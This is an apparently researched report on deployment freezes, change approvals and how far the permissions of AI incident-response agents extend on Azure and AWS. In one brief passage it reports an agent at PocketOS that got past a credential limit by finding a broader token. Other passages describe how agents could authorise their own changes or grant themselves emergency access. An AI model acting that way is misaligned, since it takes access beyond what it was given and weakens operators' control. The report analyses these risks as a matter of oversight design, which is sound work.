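These calculations assume that the agent and the calendar use the same time zone. According to GitLab's *Freeze Periods API*, freezes use UTC, the international reference time, unless the person who creates them through the API names another zone. Its example runs from 23:00 on Friday to 07:00 on Monday. If a team in New York copied the example in summer, when the city is four hours behind UTC, its freeze would run from 19:00 on Friday to 03:00 on Monday local time, and deployments could resume while the team was asleep.

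Time zone conversion can also put a window on the wrong day. GKE always stores its windows in UTC, and Google Cloud notes that this includes the days of the week in a recurring rule. The web console displays times in the administrator's own zone, but the command-line tool displays them in UTC. An administrator in Los Angeles who wants upgrades at 20:00 on Sundays in summer needs a window that starts at 03:00 on Mondays in UTC. If she converts the hour but leaves the day as Sunday, GKE will start its upgrades on Saturday evening.

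A window set in UTC also moves by an hour on the local clock whenever summer time begins or ends. Setting the window in a local time zone, as Argo CD allows, keeps it at the same local hour but can change its length on two nights a year. In Amsterdam, clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00 on the last Sunday in March, so a window from 02:00 to 04:00 lasts only one hour. The migration and its rollback need 50 minutes, so the migration must start within the first ten. On the last Sunday in October, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 happens twice, so the same window lasts three hours.

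Argo CD defines a window by its start and duration, which gives a different result in October, when the clocks go back. A two-hour window that opens the first time the clock reaches 02:00 will close when the clock reads 03:00, not 04:00. In March, 02:00 does not exist, so whether the window opens depends on how the scheduler handles missing times. These nights are worth checking by hand because the clocks change early on Sunday morning, when system administrators also tend to schedule maintenance.

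An agent can avoid most of these errors by converting each window's start and end to UTC before comparing them with the current time. The calendar should store the name of the time zone, such as "Europe/Amsterdam", because a fixed offset from UTC will be wrong for part of the year.

### Rules that combine time with other limits

GKE's exclusions can depend on the type of change as well as the date. In Google's example, a retailer forbids minor upgrades, which move the cluster to a newer Kubernetes version, from 30 September to 15 January. It still accepts small patches for most of that time, but forbids all upgrades from 19 November to 4 December and from 15 December to 5 January. This schedule lets the retailer get security fixes for most of the autumn without risking a larger change before its busiest weeks.

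By default, an Argo CD window applies to any application that matches at least one item in the window's target list. A window that lists the application "orders" and the cluster "production" therefore covers every application on the production cluster, and "orders" on every cluster. The team has to select a separate option to limit the window to "orders" on production. Without that option, an allow window lets other production applications deploy during that time and may stop them from deploying at any other time.

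A system separate from the freeze usually controls who can deploy. In GitLab, any team member with at least the Developer role can modify an environment unless the project restricts who can deploy there by protecting it. A freeze and a protected environment together limit both when deployments can happen and who can make them, but they are separate settings, and neither reflects what the other was meant to allow.

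Keeping the limits separate can create permissions that nobody approved. Suppose the bookseller approves two things for its agent, migrating the orders database on Sunday night and restarting the payments database during an incident. If it stores these as a list of times, a list of targets and a list of actions, with two entries in each, the agent can combine them in $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ ways. Six of those were never approved, including migrating the payments database during an incident. The deployment system should therefore store each approval as one rule that names who may do what, to which system, and when, and allow a change only if it matches all four parts of a rule.

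### When the calendar cannot be read

A request for the state of an AWS calendar can return an error instead of OPEN or CLOSED if the service has a fault, someone has deleted the calendar, or the agent lacks permission to read it. AWS accepts only ten such requests per second. If 600 scheduled jobs all check at 02:00, it will take at least a minute for all of them to get an answer, and some may get errors in the meantime.

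If the check fails, the agent must either go ahead (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). The AWS runbook step continues only if the answer is OPEN, so an error should stop it. GitLab's design leans towards failing open because its CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE variable exists only during a freeze, so a missing variable can mean either that there is no freeze or that something has gone wrong with one. In GitLab's *Docs*, a feedback thread, a user reported that the documented rule treated the variable as empty even though a freeze had set it, and so missed the freeze. GitLab's *Move CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE variable calculation to pipeline* explains that the rules had been running before the variable was created, and GitLab later changed when it creates the variable.

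Which choice is safer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that a freeze is in force when the calendar is unreadable, $H$ the expected harm from making the change during a freeze, and $D$ the cost of delaying it unnecessarily. Refusing is better when

$$qH > (1 - q)D.$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%, the harm would be £100,000, and a night's delay costs the bookseller £500. The expected cost is then £5,000 for going ahead and £475 for refusing. Planned work can nearly always wait, so an agent should refuse it when it can't read the calendar. If the payments page has failed and the shop is losing £10,000 an hour, refusal soon costs more than going ahead.

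An outage can also disable the calendar, as one did many of DynamoDB's recovery tools. Urgent repairs therefore need a route that doesn't depend on the calendar. A named person should authorise the change, and the system should record who did so. Otherwise the agent could treat any failed request as an emergency.

A local copy of the calendar helps during short interruptions, but it is more useful for refusing changes than for allowing them. If Friday's copy shows a freeze on Sunday, the agent loses little by waiting. But if it shows an open window, someone may have declared a freeze since, as the bookseller's managers did on Saturday in the earlier example. AWS can also send a notice whenever a calendar opens or closes, according to its *Getting the state of a change calendar*. An agent that relies only on these notices can't tell a lost notice from a calendar that hasn't changed, so it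 still needs to read the calendar before it acts.

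## Whether freezes and change approvals reduce failures

Freezes are based on the assumption that changes cause many failures and that postponing changes reduces the harm. Approval boards are based on a similar assumption, that reviewing changes reduces the harm. The evidence that changes cause failures is decent, but the evidence that freezes and boards help is much weaker. The best data come from Facebook, British financial firms and a long-running survey of software teams. These data are not experimental, and they predate operations agents built on language models.

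### Facebook's quiet weeks

In *Fail at Scale*, Maurer (2015) examined when incidents happened at Facebook, where he led a team responsible for the site's reliability. He counted an incident whenever a service missed an internal reliability target and set off an alert. The targets were strict, so most incidents were too minor for users to notice.

At Facebook, incidents were much rarer on weekends, although traffic stayed level all week. The only two weeks without incidents in one six-month period were Christmas week and the week when employees wrote peer reviews. Maurer concluded that the site was more reliable when staff were too busy to change it. Disks also fail on weekends, but automation mostly repaired such faults.

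Six months contain 26 weeks, which form 325 possible pairs, so if the two incident-free weeks had fallen at random, the chance of getting exactly this pair would be 1 in 325. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody had listed the quiet weeks in advance. If any two of five weeks, including Thanksgiving week, would have seemed an equally good fit afterwards, the chance rises to about 1 in 33, which is still suggestive.

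Traffic was steady, so lower use of the site doesn't explain the drop in incidents. But Maurer doesn't report how many changes staff made each day, so we can't calculate incidents per change. When staff are away, they also run fewer experiments and large data jobs, which can overload a system without changing it.

Maurer also doesn't say whether the postponed work caused more incidents once people returned to it. A freeze delays most changes without cancelling them, so its value depends on what happens later. Suppose it postpones $n$ changes. Let $f$ be the share that would fail if made now and $f'$ the share that will fail if made later. Let $H$ and $H'$ be the cost of an incident now and later, and $D$ the cost of the delay. The freeze is worthwhile when

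$$n f H > n f' H' + D.$$

Suppose the bookseller postpones 40 changes from December to January, and 1.6% of them would fail in either month. If an incident costs £20,000 in the Christmas rush and £4,000 in January, the expected cost falls from £12,800 to £2,560. The expected number of failures stays the same, but each one costs less. Assuming the delay itself costs nothing, the backlog would have to raise the failure rate fivefold, to 8%, to cancel this saving. A company whose incidents cost the same all year would gain nothing from such a freeze unless the delay also made the changes safer.

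### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, had figures for changes as well as incidents. Its *Implementing technology change* (2021) covers more than a million changes that 23 banks, insurers and other firms made in 2019.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
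| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The overall rate is approximate because the review gives the number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated as highly severe. Even if a freeze had blocked every change, about three quarters of the highly severe incidents would still have happened.

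The low rate for emergency changes is surprising, because firms make them in a hurry and with less review. The FCA suggests that staff may have taken particular care. It also notes that an incident was often already open when an engineer made an emergency change, so further trouble may not have been counted as a new incident. The 1.5% rate is therefore poor evidence that firms could safely skip their usual approvals.

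Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected nothing all year. The FCA doubted that the boards provided much assurance and suggested that many acted more like "flight control", preventing changes from interfering with each other.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, though, because most major changes work and even a board with perfect foresight would approve nearly all of them. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and 3.8% of the 900 it approves, or about 34, cause incidents. If every rejected change would have caused an incident, the board prevented 100 incidents. If it chose the 100 at random, it prevented about four and blocked 96 sound changes. The approval rate is 90% in both cases, and nobody finds out whether the rejected changes would have failed.

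A board that rejects no changes may still prevent some incidents if teams test more thoroughly because they expect questions, or drop weak proposals before the meeting.

The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. This seems to be evidence against long freezes, which produce large, infrequent releases. But part of the difference may come from how the FCA measured success, which included incidents per change. If a firm splits one faulty release into ten parts and only one part fails, its failure rate drops from 100% to 10%, but customers still experience one failure. The FCA's measure also included severity, duration and effects on customers, which corrects for some of this.

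The firms that released often also differed in other ways. They had less legacy technology, and 78% of those that deployed at least once a week had mostly or fully automated their deployments. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which developers and operators work as one team, had slightly higher failure rates, but the FCA drew no firm conclusion from that because the sample was small. The finding on release frequency is similarly uncertain because it is based on only 23 firms.

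### External approval and failure rates

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work with software for its 2019 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents who needed approval from outside their team for significant changes, either from a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

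DORA's 2019 survey found that respondents whose organisations required external approval for changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, but failures were only part of how it measured performance. It grouped respondents by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from incidents and what share of changes failed. Waiting for a board slows deployment, so external approval would lower an organisation's ranking even if every release worked perfectly. The survey also found no evidence that external approval was associated with fewer failed changes. This finding is more relevant, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

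DORA also tested whether approvals could do harm by making releases larger, and its survey data supported this explanation. If a board meets once a month, teams save up their changes and release them together. A larger release has more that can go wrong, and when it fails, engineers have more possible causes to check.

However, DORA observes that organisations often respond to faulty releases by adding more approvals, so some respondents may have had an approval board because their releases kept failing. Company size also complicates the comparison. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA thought the likely reasons included both heavy processes and tightly connected systems. Such systems are easy to break, and they also give managers a reason to set up a board. A single survey can't separate these influences from the effect of approvals on failures.

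One sentence in the 2019 report says that earlier research found heavy approval processes "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Literally, this means that heavier approval went with fewer failures, which contradicts the rest of the section, so it is probably a mistake. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on the same research programme, as finding "no correlation with change fail rate". The book also calls external approval worse than no approval process. That may be true for speed, but an average correlation of zero doesn't show that a particular bank can safely abolish its change approval board.

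DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a teammate review each change and that automated tests catch faults early. The peer review that Amazon introduced after the Cost Explorer outage is closer to this than to approval by a board. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams and for decisions that weigh speed against business risk. It also advises making the ordinary process fast enough to use in emergencies, so that engineers don't have to switch to an unfamiliar procedure under pressure.

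### What EU law requires of financial firms

Financial firms in the European Union must approve changes to their information systems regardless of the survey findings. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (also abbreviated DORA, but unrelated to the research programme) has applied since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all such changes in a controlled way, based on a risk assessment.

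Article 17 of a supplementary regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, sets out what a firm's procedures must contain. For ordinary changes, the main requirements are:

- The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and those who carry it out.
- The firm must document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected result.
- The firm must test the change in a controlled way and check its effect on security.
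- The firm must have a fallback procedure that settles who will abort or reverse a change that goes wrong.

A firm must have procedures with adequate safeguards in place before it makes emergency changes. Afterwards, it must document, reassess and approve each change, including any temporary workaround or patch.

Neither text requires a freeze or a change advisory board. A faster review could meet the independence rule, though a colleague on the same team may not be independent enough. Firms can easily overuse the emergency rule. The FCA found that some British firms, which the EU's rules don't cover, classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. If an EU firm did the same, up to a fifth of its changes could take effect before anyone had approved them.

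### The case against blanket freezes

Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, who work in security engineering at Netflix, argue that a freeze can cause the failures it is meant to prevent. According to the conference page for their QCon San Francisco talk, *The Freeze Paradox* (16 November 2026), the usual reaction to a serious failure is to stop all deployments. Known bugs then stay in place and security patches wait. When the freeze ends, the backlog reaches the live system all at once.

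Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with controls for each service. It classifies services by how critical they are and how far a failure would spread. The deployment pipeline also uses test coverage and a score for confidence in each deployment. Teams can choose to deploy even during a major incident or a popular launch. They release to a small share of users or one region first, and bypassing a control leaves a record.

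The argument that a freeze creates a risky backlog is convincing. Suppose the bookseller's teams keep making ten changes a week during a five-week freeze. If they release all 50 on the first morning afterward and the site fails, responders have 50 possible causes to check. Two changes that are harmless separately can also break something together, and 50 changes form 1,225 pairs. If the teams release five batches of ten instead, only 225 of those pairs fall within the same batch. Changes in different batches can still conflict, but engineers will know that the latest batch triggered the failure.

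The conference page gives no figures on failures before and after Netflix changed its policy, so the case rests on reasoning and the experience of one unusual company. Netflix runs thousands of services that teams can deploy separately. Jain and Narayan accept that a freeze may have been reasonable for a single large program with a few services around it, which is still what many organisations have. They also play down a benefit of freezing changes after an unexplained failure, which is that it keeps other teams from making changes that responders would also have to investigate while looking for the cause.

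A company can answer most of their objections by limiting the freeze to systems whose failure would be expensive, or to the riskiest kinds of change, as the retailer in Google's example does. The bookseller could freeze changes to its checkout and orders database in December while still allowing changes to the page of author interviews.

Petazzoni told IT Brew that companies could spread features postponed by a freeze across January instead of releasing them in the same week. Bryan Krieger, the technology chief at RapidScale, was more concerned about the rush before a freeze. He advised telling product managers about the freeze early so that they can decide which projects matter most. Without such planning, a freeze may only move risky releases to the day before it starts.

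An exception to a freeze for a security fix should let the fix start before the freeze ends but still require a gradual rollout, because an urgent fix can also cause an outage. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed a security tool to protect its customers from a flaw in React, a popular programming framework. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the change went to data centres in hundreds of cities at once and disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. An automatic update to its bot detection had caused a longer outage in the same way less than three weeks earlier. Cloudflare decided to roll out such configuration changes gradually, as it already did with new software.

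A company with 200 services could test its freeze policy by freezing 100 of them at random, letting the rest continue with gradual rollouts, and counting incidents in both groups until the frozen teams had released their backlog. But at two changes per service per week, each group would make only about 1,000 changes in five weeks, or 16 incidents' worth at the FCA's average rate. Chance alone could easily move that count to 12 or 20, so the company would have to repeat the test for several years or pool its results with other companies'.

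### The outages of November 2026

In the week of the Netflix talk, a run of outages made the dilemma over security patches a political issue. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine between 12 and 17 November. Six of them had at least a partial public explanation:

| Organisation | Date | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (email) | 12 November | Software defects, combined with a surge in traffic and reduced capacity |
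| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A newly installed router that flooded the network |
| Workday | 13 November | Services at a disaster recovery site that wrote to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A patch for flaws in PHP, a language used to run websites |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |

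Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, explained the outages by saying that companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). He told a House committee that the outages were separate events connected with maintenance and technical changes (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). He and other officials ruled out a coordinated attack.

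The number of patches grew because AI models were finding far more flaws. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. Administrators who must install so many fixes may test each one less.

But the published explanations support only part of Clayton's claim. Surfing Complexity points out that reporting had explicitly tied only the NSA's outage to vulnerability patching. The FAA's trouble began while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre, which is a change to a live system but not a security patch. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), two unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages seemed linked to rapid patching, but this is weak support without details of the individual failures.

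No official showed that outages were more frequent than usual. Large organisations have failures every week, and after the failures at Microsoft and the FAA made headlines, journalists had more reason to report the next one. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

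There are now so many patches that exempting all security fixes from a freeze would leave little of the freeze in place. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes figures from Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a security research firm. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or roughly 1.4%. A company could exempt only fixes for those vulnerabilities and for any flaw that would let an outsider take over an important system. Attackers will eventually exploit some of the others, so a long freeze should include a few scheduled dates for testing and installing the delayed patches.

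### What carries over to agents

Agents could remove the natural pauses that Maurer observed. Facebook's engineers made fewer changes at Christmas because they were at home, without needing a rule. An agent will keep making changes over Christmas unless someone stops it, and fewer people are working then to notice a mistake. An organisation that has always been quiet in late December may therefore need its first formal freeze once its agents can make changes.

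The number of incidents depends on how many changes a firm makes as well as how often they fail. The average firm in the FCA's review made 35,000 changes in 2019, which at a 1.6% failure rate means about 560 incidents. If agents made ten times as many changes and failed equally often, the firm would have about 5,600. To stay at 560, it would have to cut its failure rate to 0.16%. Many of an agent's changes may be smaller than an engineer's and do less damage, but nobody can infer how much less from 2019 data on human teams.

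Frequent releases are associated with success, but the firms that released often had usually automated their deployments and replaced much of their old technology first. If those investments made the releases safe, a company that lets its agents deploy as often without similar investments will get more failures. Before letting an agent deploy every hour, a company should check that its tests catch faulty changes and that it can reverse a bad release quickly.

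Agents also make the end of a freeze riskier. An agent can prepare hundreds of changes during a five-week freeze and release them within minutes of the reopening. Reconciliation loops can have a similar effect without a queue. When a deny window closes in Argo CD, the next automatic sync can apply everything that teams have added to the declared configuration since the freeze began. A staggered restart therefore needs an hourly limit on automated changes, because asking teams to space out their releases won't slow the software down.

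Human review becomes harder as volume grows. If agents propose 1,000 changes a week and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 83 hours, more than two people can do in a normal working week. Reviewers with less time will start to approve changes after a glance, and this is hard to detect from the approval rate because most of the changes are sound anyway. DORA warns against giving every change the same review for this reason. Automated tests can handle small edits that are easy to reverse, which leaves people time to review riskier changes, such as a command that deletes a database.

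A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting faulty changes, blocked from running, among the genuine requests. A reviewer who approves 97% of genuine changes and rejects 18 of 20 planted faults is doing the job well, while one who approves all 20 faults only delays the agent by a few minutes.

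## Incident-response agents and when their authority ends

When a system fails at 3 a.m., there is little time for review, and the colleague who could approve a repair may be asleep. Microsoft and Amazon each sell an operations agent, built on language models, that investigates failures and can repair some of them. Microsoft's is Azure SRE Agent, for systems in its Azure cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running). Amazon's was AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026, when the company introduced its successor, AWS Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

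Both agents can make changes during an incident window. But their permission depends on roles, modes and approvals, and it doesn't obviously end when someone closes the incident.

### What starts the agents and what they can change

AWS says its agent starts investigating as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* also lists a manual start and a webhook (a message that a monitoring tool sends automatically) as triggers. Engineers can also give the agent tasks in a chat at any time and set up custom agents that run on a schedule. Azure's agent works from incident response plans, scheduled tasks and chat requests. Either agent can therefore start work before anyone has declared an incident.

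Until 25 August 2026, AWS's agent could read a customer's systems but not change them. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new write access within days. A change goes through these steps:

1. An administrator gives the agent a role, which sets the most it can ever do.
2. The agent proposes an operation and pauses.
3. An operator approves or rejects it.
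4. If the operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects.
5. The agent makes the change.

AWS also keeps a list of operations that these credentials may include, and the agent refuses some operations whatever the role allows. If $R$ is the set of operations in the role, $S$ the set in the temporary credentials and $G$ the set the agent refuses, it can carry out only

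$$E = (R \cap S) \setminus G.$$

$G$ contains deletions, changes to the limits that AWS customers place on roles, and operations that would pass a role to another service. These operations are refused even if an operator approves them, so someone who wants to delete a server has to use her own credentials. This rule would have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS, provided the agent had no access to other credentials.

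The standard role is very broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows every operation on every resource, except most of those that manage accounts, identities and credentials. AWS says the policy is for changes "during operational events", but it contains no condition on the time or on whether an incident is open. Only the narrow credentials and the operator's approval limit a particular change. Customers can write a narrower role and have good reason to do so.

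Azure's agent has a wider range of actions. Microsoft says it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that it has permission to run. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* described two ways of controlling it. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that follows this advice has to change the plan's default. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automating the ones the team consistently approves. That is sensible if the reviewers read each proposal, but reviewers who approve everything at a glance would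 also produce a record of consistent approval.

Review mode requires approval only for actions on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post a message without approval, and a team that connects it to tools outside Azure has to add its own checks on those tools.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A response plan, a schedule or a user | An alert, ticket, webhook, schedule or user |
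| What it can change | Anything its permissions allow through Azure's command-line tool | Operations on AWS's list, with no deletions |
| Approval | Every infrastructure change in Review mode, none in Autonomous mode | Every change |
| Whose permissions it uses | Its own, or an administrator's for one operation | A role the customer provides, cut down to the approved operation |
| What remains afterwards | Its own permissions | The role, which it can't use without another approval |

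In the last row, Azure's agent has standing access if it runs in Autonomous mode with permission to make changes. AWS's agent doesn't, because the role alone doesn't let it change anything.

### One incident from alert to closure

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents of this kind and gives an example of a fault that misleads responders. A new release of a payment service never discards old items from its memory. The service slows down, checkout pages retry their requests, and the extra traffic slows it further. A restart empties the memory and helps for a while, but only rolling back the release removes the cause.

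Suppose a bookseller has decided in advance that its agent may restart the payment service once someone declares an incident.

| Time | Event | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | An alert reports slow payments, and the agent starts reading logs | Nothing |
| 02:15 | The on-call engineer declares an incident | It may restart the payment service |
| 02:17 | The agent restarts the service, which recovers and then slows again | As before |
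| 02:26 | The agent traces the fault to Wednesday's release, and the engineer approves a rollback | It may also roll back that release, once |
| 02:31 | The rollback takes effect | Restarts only |
| 02:50 | Payments are normal, but delayed orders are still in a queue | Restarts only |
| 03:10 | The queue is empty, and the engineer closes the incident | Nothing |

The agent's authority to make changes begins at 02:15, widens at 02:26, narrows once the rollback is complete and should end at 03:10. Zhao and colleagues write $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ for the set of actions an agent may take at time $t$ without a new human decision. Here the set should be empty at 02:14 and at 03:11, even though the agent, its tools and the payment service are the same as they were in between.

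The engineer waits 20 minutes after payments recover because, as Zhao and colleagues note, recovery also depends on the queues behind a service. If she closed the incident at 02:50 and the backlog overloaded the payment service at 02:55, the agent could not restart it until someone declared a new incident. If she went to bed without closing the incident, the agent could keep restarting the service until morning.

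Azure's agent could follow this timetable in Review mode if the engineer is an administrator, because she would approve each change. In Autonomous mode, with permission to manage the payment service, it could restart the service at 02:10, roll back the release, and restart the service again at 03:30, all without asking anyone. Microsoft attaches the mode to a response plan or task and the permissions to the agent. Its description of run modes includes no rule that closing an incident changes either.

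AWS's agent would ask for approval before the restart and again before the rollback. At 03:30, after the incident had ended, it could still request another restart in the chat, and an operator could approve it, perhaps without knowing that the incident was over. The restart would then have one person's approval but no active incident to justify it.

The bookseller could close this gap by connecting its incident records to the agent's permissions. A small program would add the agent's write role when someone declares an incident and remove it when the incident closes. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines can block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Closing an incident could trigger a similar cutoff.

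A person or a separate program should at least decide when an incident closes. If one agent declared the incident, made the repairs and decided when the incident was over, it would also decide how long its own authority lasted. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird, a company that sells an AI agent for reliability work, introduced a product in December 2026 that makes its agent the incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgement. PagerDuty's guidance keeps a human commander away from repairs so that she can direct the response.

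### Cases the incident window handles badly

Suppose the alert at 02:10 is false. A monitoring tool has lost its connection to the payment service and reports that the service is down, although customers are paying normally. If the alert opens the incident window, an agent in Autonomous mode can restart the healthy service and cause a real outage. The restart would pass the test for a change inside its window, because the window is open, covers the payment service and is still approved.

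An alert should therefore start an investigation but not permit a change. Before allowing changes, the bookseller could require either a second sign of trouble from a different source, such as a fall in completed payments, or a person's declaration of an incident. It should also prevent the agent from opening the incident window itself. Azure's agent can create work items in other systems, so if a company treated every new incident ticket as a declaration, the agent might be able to authorize its own changes.

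A repair can also require changes to a second service. The rollback at 02:31 might fail because the older payment software needs an older setting in the orders service. The agent's authority covers only payments, so it needs a new approval, preferably from someone who knows what else depends on that setting. AWS's temporary credentials would enforce this boundary if the operator had approved only the payment rollback. But AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels. A tired engineer may choose the broader one to avoid another prompt, so the request should list everything the broader approval would add.

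On Azure, only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve a change in Review mode. The role is assigned for the agent, not for the orders service, so an administrator may be approving a change to software she has never seen. The bookseller should make the owner of each service responsible for approving changes to it, even if an administrator enters the approval in Azure.

If the payment fault occurs during a December freeze, the incident lifts the freeze for only some changes. A sensible exception would let responders restore the service to a previous working state. That would cover rolling back Wednesday's release but not deploying a new release that corrects the memory fault, because customers can pay again after the rollback and the permanent repair can wait. The agent could instead submit the proposed correction to the change process as a ticket, which Microsoft says many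 teams prefer when change management applies.

Sometimes a rollback is impossible, for example because the new release has already converted the payment records, and only new code will restore the service. Responders should then treat deploying that code as an emergency change and name someone to approve it. The agent shouldn't treat its authority to restore the service as permission to deploy the code.

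A proposed repair may still be awaiting approval when the incident closes. For example, an agent asks at 03:05 to add two servers to clear the order queue faster, and nobody answers. The queue empties by itself, and the engineer closes the incident at 03:10. At 09:00 a colleague finds the request, assumes it is urgent and approves it. An AWS agent pauses when it asks for approval and resumes when it gets an answer. The structure that carries the answer has no field for an expiry time, although the service may set a limit elsewhere. Two unnecessary servers cost little, but a rollback approved this late could remove a working release in the middle of the morning.

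Closing an incident should cancel its unanswered change requests. A team that still wants one of those changes can resubmit it as ordinary work, stating the current reason and risks.

A task that resumes after an outage is harder, because the agent may not know how long it was away. Suppose the rollback covers six servers and the agent loses its connection after three. The engineers finish the work by hand, find the memory fault and install a corrected release on all six at 04:00 under their own emergency approval. The agent reconnects at 04:20, resumes its plan from 02:26 and puts the old release back on the remaining three servers. The slow enactor at DynamoDB made a similar mistake when it applied a plan that newer ones had already replaced.

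An agent that reconnects should first recheck the system's state and whether the incident is still open. If anyone else has changed the system while the agent was disconnected, it should discard its old plan, even if the incident is still open and the plan's approval would still be valid.

### Break-glass access

Emergency access is often called "break-glass" access, after the pane someone breaks to reach a fire alarm. It gives a responder wider permissions than she normally has, without the usual wait for approval. In exchange, the system alerts other people, records what she does, removes the permissions after a short time and queues the case for review.

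Let $t_{\text{grant}}$ be the time at which she receives the access, $L$ its maximum length and $t_{\text{close}}$ the time at which the incident closes. The access should end at

$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_{\text{grant}} + L,\ t_{\text{close}}).$$

If the bookseller's engineer takes emergency access to the orders service at 02:35 with a limit of 30 minutes, her access ends at 03:05, five minutes before the incident closes. She can renew it if she needs more time, which makes her confirm that the emergency is continuing. The time limit also protects the company if she forgets to close the incident, and closing the incident ends her access early if the repair takes only five minutes.

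The limit $L$ has to be long enough for the repair and for undoing it. If a repair takes ten minutes and reversing it takes another ten, a 30-minute limit would be enough, but with a 15-minute limit the engineer could lose access halfway through the reversal. That may be worse than leaving the original fault alone.

If Azure's agent lacks permission for an operation, it can ask an administrator to authorise it with her own credentials. According to Microsoft, the agent returns to its own permissions when the operation completes. This is stricter than a time limit because the borrowed access covers only one operation. An agent with only read access must ask before it restarts anything, so it may have to wait for a person even in Autonomous mode.

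Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a similar division of work among people, in which an ordinary user can ask the agent to draft a repair plan but a manager with the administrator role must approve it. Companies should keep at least one of these managers on call, because the first time nobody answers at night, someone will probably respond by giving the agent permanent permission.

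An agent shouldn't be able to grant itself break-glass (emergency) access. Agents often run into permission errors, and an agent that can always get past them by declaring an emergency has no real limit on its permissions. At PocketOS, an agent got past a credential problem by finding a token with broader permissions. A person should grant emergency access and state its purpose, even if the agent then carries out the repair.

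Reviewers should later compare the recorded commands with the incident and check whether the responder needed the access, whether she used it for anything else and whether it ended on time. They should also investigate frequent use. If engineers use emergency access every week to restart the same service, the company should make that restart an ordinary permission with its own limits.

### How well agents find the cause

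Companies that sell these agents report large time savings. AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian claimed "3–5x faster incident resolution" for the company's agent in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026). At that rate, a failure that used to take two hours to resolve would take 24 to 40 minutes.

AWS also publishes results from its customers. At Western Governors University, an online university, the agent traced a disruption to the configuration of one function, and the university resolved it in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, used the agent while its engineers were busy with a hackathon. The agent ruled out an authentication problem and found that a new version of the code could not handle a value in the database. The investigation took 20 to 30 minutes, and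 Zenchef estimated that engineers would have needed one to two hours.

These are plausible successes, but AWS chose them for a page that promotes the product. The customers also compared a measured time with an estimate of how long people would have taken on the same fault. A fair test would include cases where the agent led engineers to the wrong service and made the outage longer.

AWS claimed three to five times faster resolution almost five months before its agent could change anything. Any time saved at that point came from faster investigation and better repair plans, with people making the changes. The figure suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on write access, and it isn't evidence for autonomous repair.

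Zhao and colleagues reach a similar view after examining 22 systems that use language models and classifying each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen retrieved information or gave advice, six chose their own diagnostic queries but could not make changes, and two had authority to make changes. Bilal and colleagues found a larger share with that authority, but they also counted systems that could only propose changes.

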